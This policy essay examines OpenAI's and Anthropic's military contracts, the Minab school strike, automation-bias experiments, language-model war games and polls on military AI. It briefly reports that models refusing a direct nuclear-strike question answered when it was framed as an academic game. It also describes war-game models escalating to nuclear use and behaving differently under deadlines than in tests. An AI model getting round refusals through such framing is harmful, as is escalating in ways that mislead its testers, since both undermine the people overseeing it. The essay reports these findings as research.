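OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. It argued that usage policies alone are a weak safeguard, and said it would also rely on controls it runs itself. The model stays on cloud servers, where OpenAI can run and update classifiers, programs that check for prohibited uses. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI said it would not supply a version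 without safety training or guardrails.

If these controls work, they are an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, because Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do. But OpenAI overstated the protection when it said that keeping the model in the cloud made fully autonomous weapons impossible. A drone can take instructions from a distant server as long as its data link works. The cloud restriction does rule out running the model on board a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts the link. It doesn't limit decision-support systems, which can run on servers. A classifier may detect a request to track an American's phone, but it can't easily detect whether an officer read the evidence before approving a strike.

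Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed. He said it had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, but the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms, and had told it that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

### What a legal limit adds to the law

OpenAI's contract bars the military from using its model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause adds little to the policy's existing limits. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the policy.

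A contract clause that repeats the law can still be useful. An AI company usually has no right to sue when the government breaks a surveillance law, but the clause gives the company grounds to end the deal.

A contract can also preserve today's rules after the government loosens them. OpenAI says its contract does this, which would matter a great deal now that Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons. The published wording only partly supports the claim. A sentence about testing cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. Trump's June memorandum on suppliers' control of military AI may also make it harder for OpenAI to end the contract or tighten its classifiers.

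OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the contract's limits on surveillance after the deal was announced. The original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but Axios pointed out that the ban did not cover location, browsing and financial records that the government can buy from data brokers. After a public backlash, Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the terms. The new language, which OpenAI published on 2 March, prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

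The ban on using purchased data addresses the gap in the law that Anthropic had complained about. But it covers only "intentional" surveillance, a word that a former Pentagon official called "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). If an analyst asked the model to find a foreign agent's contacts in a large set of phone records, and the model profiled thousands of Americans along the way, the Pentagon could say it never meant to monitor them.

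Altman got this concession when the Pentagon was starting a war and had just broken with Anthropic, the supplier of its only classified model. Anthropic's refusal probably strengthened his bargaining position, and the public anger gave him a reason to use it.

### The disputed "minimal refusal rates"

In September, The Intercept published a contract paper, labelled P00003, that it had obtained through its lawsuit. The paper required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. In a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to the contents of a version numbered P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

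A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to the phrase. He said the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

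Evans's account is specific, and the signed contract would quickly disprove it if it were false. The two sides may also have used the number P00003 for both a draft and the final text. But neither side had released the final text when The Intercept published its story. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading, and the government blacked out everything under it.

Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since any model meant for targeting staff has to refuse less often than the consumer version of ChatGPT, which refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. Anthropic also advertised that Claude Gov refuses less often. A model that very rarely refuses could still decline the few requests that matter most, and neither side has disclosed which requests OpenAI's military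 models decline.

### The drone-swarm contest

The Pentagon is also running a $100 million contest for technology that lets people command swarms of autonomous drones by voice. OpenAI joined a team led by Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review. This suggests its reviewers can still stop some weapons work, even though the company has dropped its written ban on it.

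Press reports have linked Musk's companies to the contest too, but it isn't clear what they would build. In the 2018 pledge, Musk promised not to support weapons that kill people without a human making the final decision. Whether an entry would break that promise depends on whether an officer or the drones choose the targets. An officer who says "hit the truck by the bridge" has chosen the target, but the order "clear the valley" leaves the drones to decide what to attack, and anyone who built a system that does this has helped to make the kind of weapon the pledge forbids. An officer can't select targets one by one for dozens of drones, so a large swarm would be of limited use if it accepted only specific orders.

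OpenAI didn't sign the pledge, but it has said nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It could argue that the officer directs the swarm and the model only translates orders. That argument is reasonable for an order about one truck, but less so if the model has to turn "clear the valley" into a plan.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has explained what Claude did. It might have summarised intelligence reports, helped to plan the raid or done something more routine.

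More is known about the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Pentagon policy still required a person to select every target.

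Claude's share of this work is less certain. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the uses included "target identification". A source close to Anthropic said in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively but did not draw up lists of targets. Both accounts could be true if analysts or other software proposed a site and Claude then summarised what the military knew about it.

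The faster targeting has not produced a quick victory. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His comment is relevant to the claim that AI reduces harm by shortening wars, though nobody knows how long this war would have lasted without Maven.

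### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died.

President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. But the military's preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible and said outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake, according to The New York Times (2026). The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, Defense One reported.

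To catch this kind of error, military intelligence officers are supposed to check old targeting data against newer images or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources identified a school on the site. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. In July three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

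The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the mistake, but AI's role is not settled. Central Command declined to comment on that role while the investigation continued. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that Claude-powered Maven software was not necessarily involved in the attack. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not published any findings more than 120 days after the strike.

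AI could have contributed even if it did not choose the school. Defense One argues that Maven processes targets faster than people can validate them, and critics repeated the warning at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Preparing 1,000 targets for one day leaves less time to check each one. But the database error was about ten years old, and intelligence officers could have corrected it long before the war. If commanders did ignore warnings, they might also have ignored them with slower software.

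Better software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. People who favour working with the military can fairly cite this as the kind of improvement an outside engineer could make.

In June Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike. He said that Anthropic did not know, and that such a use would not have crossed its limits. He was right about the limits, because as far as anyone knows, a person approved the target. The Pentagon could have accepted everything Anthropic asked for in February and still attacked the school in the same way. Anthropic's limits were never meant to prevent mistakes of this kind, although the military was using Claude most in decision-support systems.

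### Cuts to the Pentagon's own safeguards

While the Pentagon was adopting these models, it was shrinking the offices that try to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence opened in 2023 and trained military staff to reduce civilian harm. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, and the Pentagon abandoned a database for recording civilian harm. Two defence officials said the centre's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

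The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully carried out any objective of its civilian-harm plan by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). Central Command's leaders had defended the programme on military grounds, writing that it "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", The Advocate reported. In April a senior Pentagon official proposed restarting it.

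Weapons testing has also suffered. The operational testing office was halved, and the Brennan Center for Justice says that cuts across the department make it harder to ensure that systems using AI work as promised.

Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger programme would have prevented deaths in Iran, but they thought it would have brought immediate inquiries and more openness. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after American forces had used 13,629 munitions. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, has recorded hundreds of incidents. Without better records, the Pentagon can't work out whether Maven has reduced the harm from each strike, let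 alone the total harm.

AI could do some of the work of the staff who left. The centre used Maven to develop a tool that gives commanders a fuller picture of where civilians are, and a defence official called it a better layer of protection. In an Army exercise, a prototype assistant cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent. This is promising, but the figure measures only speed, and the nine remaining staff have little capacity to check the assessments for accuracy.

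Suppliers' contract terms can't replace these offices. An AI company has no authority to interview a missile crew or inspect a damaged building, and Amodei didn't know whether his company's product had been involved at Minab. "Any lawful use" clauses also depend on the military following its own rules, and the inspector general had found that the military was not carrying out its plan to protect civilians. OpenAI's cleared engineers might notice and report a problem, but officials would still have to act on the report.

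Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require a "five-second rule" so that operators have at least a few seconds to think before AI weapons strike. That might help when a drone is closing in on a moving vehicle. It would not have saved the school, because someone looking at the old entry for five seconds would still have seen a military building. For fixed targets, a more useful rule would block a strike until someone had compared the site with recent images. Intelligence officers were already supposed to do this when the data was old. A supplier could build that check into the software, and Palantir is better placed to do so than OpenAI or Anthropic because it makes the program military staff use to plan the strikes.

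## Experiments and surveys on human oversight, escalation and public acceptance

As far as anyone knows, a person approved every target that American forces struck in Iran. How much this approval protects civilians depends on how well people check software output, which researchers can test outside of war.

People can misjudge a machine's advice in two ways. Automation bias means relying on the advice more than its record justifies. Algorithm aversion means rejecting it even when it is better than one's own judgment. Both can kill. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recall two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the automatic tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to three deaths. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but they shot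 it down anyway, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### How people handle AI advice

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, ran the largest of these experiments with Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and taught them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds a "team member" then gave an opinion, randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

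People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those who knew most. A moderate amount of knowledge seems to make people most willing to defer. People who were better at the task switched less often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every one wrong.

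These figures measure how often people switched, which is sometimes the right choice. Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets adopted its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for other differences. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds, including those when the AI was right.

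The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds counted, but this figure is hard to interpret. According to the paper, the count includes only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the number of rounds counted is close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, so some of the "rejections" may have come from people who were already right.

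Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been through extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. A commander would want them to behave this way, provided the description of the testing is true. An officer in a real headquarters has to trust that description, which is harder after the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

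The cadets may have done better because of their training, or because West Point selects people who are good at such tasks. They were also volunteers, and ChatGPT came into wide use between the two surveys.

The most realistic experiments come from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026; abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but calls the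 work "a single study with clear limitations".

This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers inevitably approve whatever a computer suggests. Research on civilians supports the same conclusion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something like their normal work. Several of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had little reason to check anything.

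But preferring a human analyst's advice is different from catching a machine's errors. If an explanation makes soldiers more willing to approve a strike, it helps only when the recommendation is sound.

### What a short experiment leaves out

Half the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes, whereas an officer using Maven may judge targets for a whole shift, after weeks in which the software has seldom been wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make people worse at catching its errors, and an experiment in which half the advice is wrong would not show this effect.

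Even an alert officer may see nothing to correct. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that AI can narrow a commander's choices before the commander knows there was a choice to make. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, senior officers are at fault, and no test of individual judgment will detect the problem. At Minab, the fault seems to have been in an old database instead.

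People may also ignore software meant to restrain them. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. Their findings suggest that people sometimes give no weight to a decision-support tool's data. An engineer who adds a warning about a nearby school can't assume it will change officers' decisions until someone tests it on the officers who will see it.

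Even a good check can't compensate for a very large increase in the number of targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Suppose 5 per cent of the targets are mistakes in both cases. The human process lets five wrong targets through if nobody catches any mistakes, while the AI system lets through about 180 even if reviewers catch four out of five. Shereshevsky's own worry is about the correctly identified targets. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. He presents this as theory and says nobody knows whether armies fighting in cities would destroy much less without the software.

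Good reviewers also block some lawful strikes, which commanders will notice. If they reject a tenth of the sound targets, the army loses more than 1,700 lawful strikes in that year while avoiding about 730 mistaken ones. This is an excellent trade for civilians, but a general who is short of time may disagree, and he can count the lost strikes more easily than the avoided mistakes.

### Language models in war games

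Research on escalation began with simple simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries while another model described the consequences. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree early on, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but they came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern.

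Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national-security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' behavior.

Those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

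In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a lesser attack or threat. The models had eight ways to make a concession, from a token gesture to complete surrender, but none chose any of them in 329 turns.

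GPT-5.2's record is the most worrying for anyone who has to certify a model as safe, because a tester who ran only games without a deadline would have called it cautious. In those games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. When the scenario had a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. He also can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of other features of the scenarios that had one.

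Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much milder results. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a list. The models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. No model chose nuclear use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Scale AI sells to the Pentagon and so has an interest in the subject, but the team released its scenarios and the models' answers for others to check.

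Part of the gap between 95 and 1.9 per cent arises because Payne's games each involved about 31 decisions on average, with two players choosing on each of almost 16 turns. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. Differences in design probably explain the rest. Payne's models had an opponent, a way to win and sometimes a final turn after which defeat was permanent, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single decision.

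The models' choices also depended on how the prompt was worded. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In another game, reported in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight of its models escalated more after coercive prompts, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation.

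The models were also inconsistent when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the benchmark's escalation questions, so a planner who asked the same question twice could get two different recommendations.

### From a game to a deployed tool

In Payne's games the model played the head of government, whereas in a headquarters it might summarise reports or draft options for people who can reject them. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. No humans played the same games, so we cannot tell how many people would also have used nuclear weapons when the rules rewarded winning and nobody could die.

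A deployed system may also include instructions, filters and secret data that these experiments lacked. Filters may offer only limited protection, however. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the language experiment took part when researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game. Military planners regularly play war games, and a model can't easily distinguish an exercise from a real plan.

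Jensen and colleagues are concerned that a model could have a subtler effect by shaping the assessments and options that reach a leader. To measure this, researchers would have to give an AI assistant to some teams of officers but not others, put them through the same crisis, and compare how far each team escalated. The existing games also provide little evidence about the military's most common use of these models in war. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), earlier simulations measured escalation or cooperation but not whether a model's choice of targets was legal or moral.

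If an appeal to norms in a prompt can reduce escalation, the case for engagement is moderately stronger. The people who write the prompts and train the models would have real influence over one of the gravest risks, and they might be able to use it without persuading a general. But a customer can rewrite a prompt as easily as a supplier can, and can make it more aggressive.

### Whether assurances raise approval

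The argument about legitimation depends on what makes people accept military AI. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?* describes an early YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz then tested how firm that opposition was and found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, as he explains in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). In later American experiments, support also depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones.

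Both results suggest that a reassuring executive could change minds, since such executives tend to say "we need this" and "it makes fewer mistakes". The size of the effect is uncertain. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that the existing experiments are almost all American and often use "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

None of these experiments tested whether the same assurance works better when it comes from a technology leader known for warning about AI. A suitable test would describe the same targeting system to all participants. One group would read no assurance, and the others would read an identical promise of human control from a Pentagon official, an executive who has warned about AI, or an executive who has not. Half of each group would also be told about a real safeguard, such as independent testers with the power to block the system.

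It would be legitimation if the worried executive's promise raised approval more than the official's did, even among people who had heard of no safeguard. The researchers should also ask participants whether Congress ought to set limits, because a promise that made people less interested in a law would do more damage than one that only made them like the product. They could then tell all participants that the system had helped to hit a school and ask who was to blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) measured how much the public blames drone operators for such mistakes, but an AI company would want to know how much blame falls on the supplier.

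Each of the eight groups would need about 1,600 people, or nearly 13,000 in total, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. That would be expensive, but not much larger than the surveys of 9,000 people that researchers in this field already run. A smaller survey of congressional staff or AI engineers might matter more, since their objections can stop a contract.

### What the public and AI workers think

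*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the best recent survey of the public, which covers nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Ipsos polled 9,000 people in January 2026 as part of a survey by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have been rated lower.

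People were more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests attacks during combat. The public therefore draws the line roughly where Anthropic did, at weapons that act alone, and is fairly relaxed about the decision-support systems that armed forces use much more. The survey was done before the war with Iran, and some people may have changed their minds since Minab.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see AI as more dangerous were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, after allowing for other attitudes. This is small compared with the 0.45 for seeing AI as beneficial, but the direction matters for leaders who warn about AI and also sell it to armies. Their warnings might make military AI seem more necessary, because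 a powerful technology is frightening in an enemy's hands. Or people who take AI seriously may score higher on everything. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment that showed some people a warning first could.

American polls during the Anthropic dispute mostly favoured the company. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, paid Morning Consult to question 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53 per cent thought AI companies should be allowed to bar uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent said companies must give the military full access. About half wanted AI-controlled weapons to be researched but not deployed, and 21 per cent favoured deployment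 (ITIF).

Opinion divided partly along party lines. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 57 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called penalising Anthropic an overreach, while 44 per cent of Republicans thought the penalty necessary (ITIF). Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports higher support for limits, but the group campaigns for them and published the poll itself.

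A 2025 survey by Gallup and Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that 60 per cent of Americans distrust AI somewhat or fully, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI*. The think tank wants the country to adopt AI faster, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that figure. The figure also suggests that if technology leaders have been trying to reassure the public about AI in general, they have had little success.

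The surveys of people who build AI are older. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, particularly logistics. In 2020 the Moskovitz-funded CSET published a survey of American AI professionals. Most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing when the work had humanitarian uses.

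Both surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Staff letters are more recent but include only the people willing to sign. The roughly 560 Google employees who objected to the classified deal in April 2026 could represent a small minority, or a much larger group who mostly didn't sign because they feared for their jobs. An anonymous survey at the companies that now supply the Pentagon would help to show which is true. It would also show executives how many engineers might resign over a contract.
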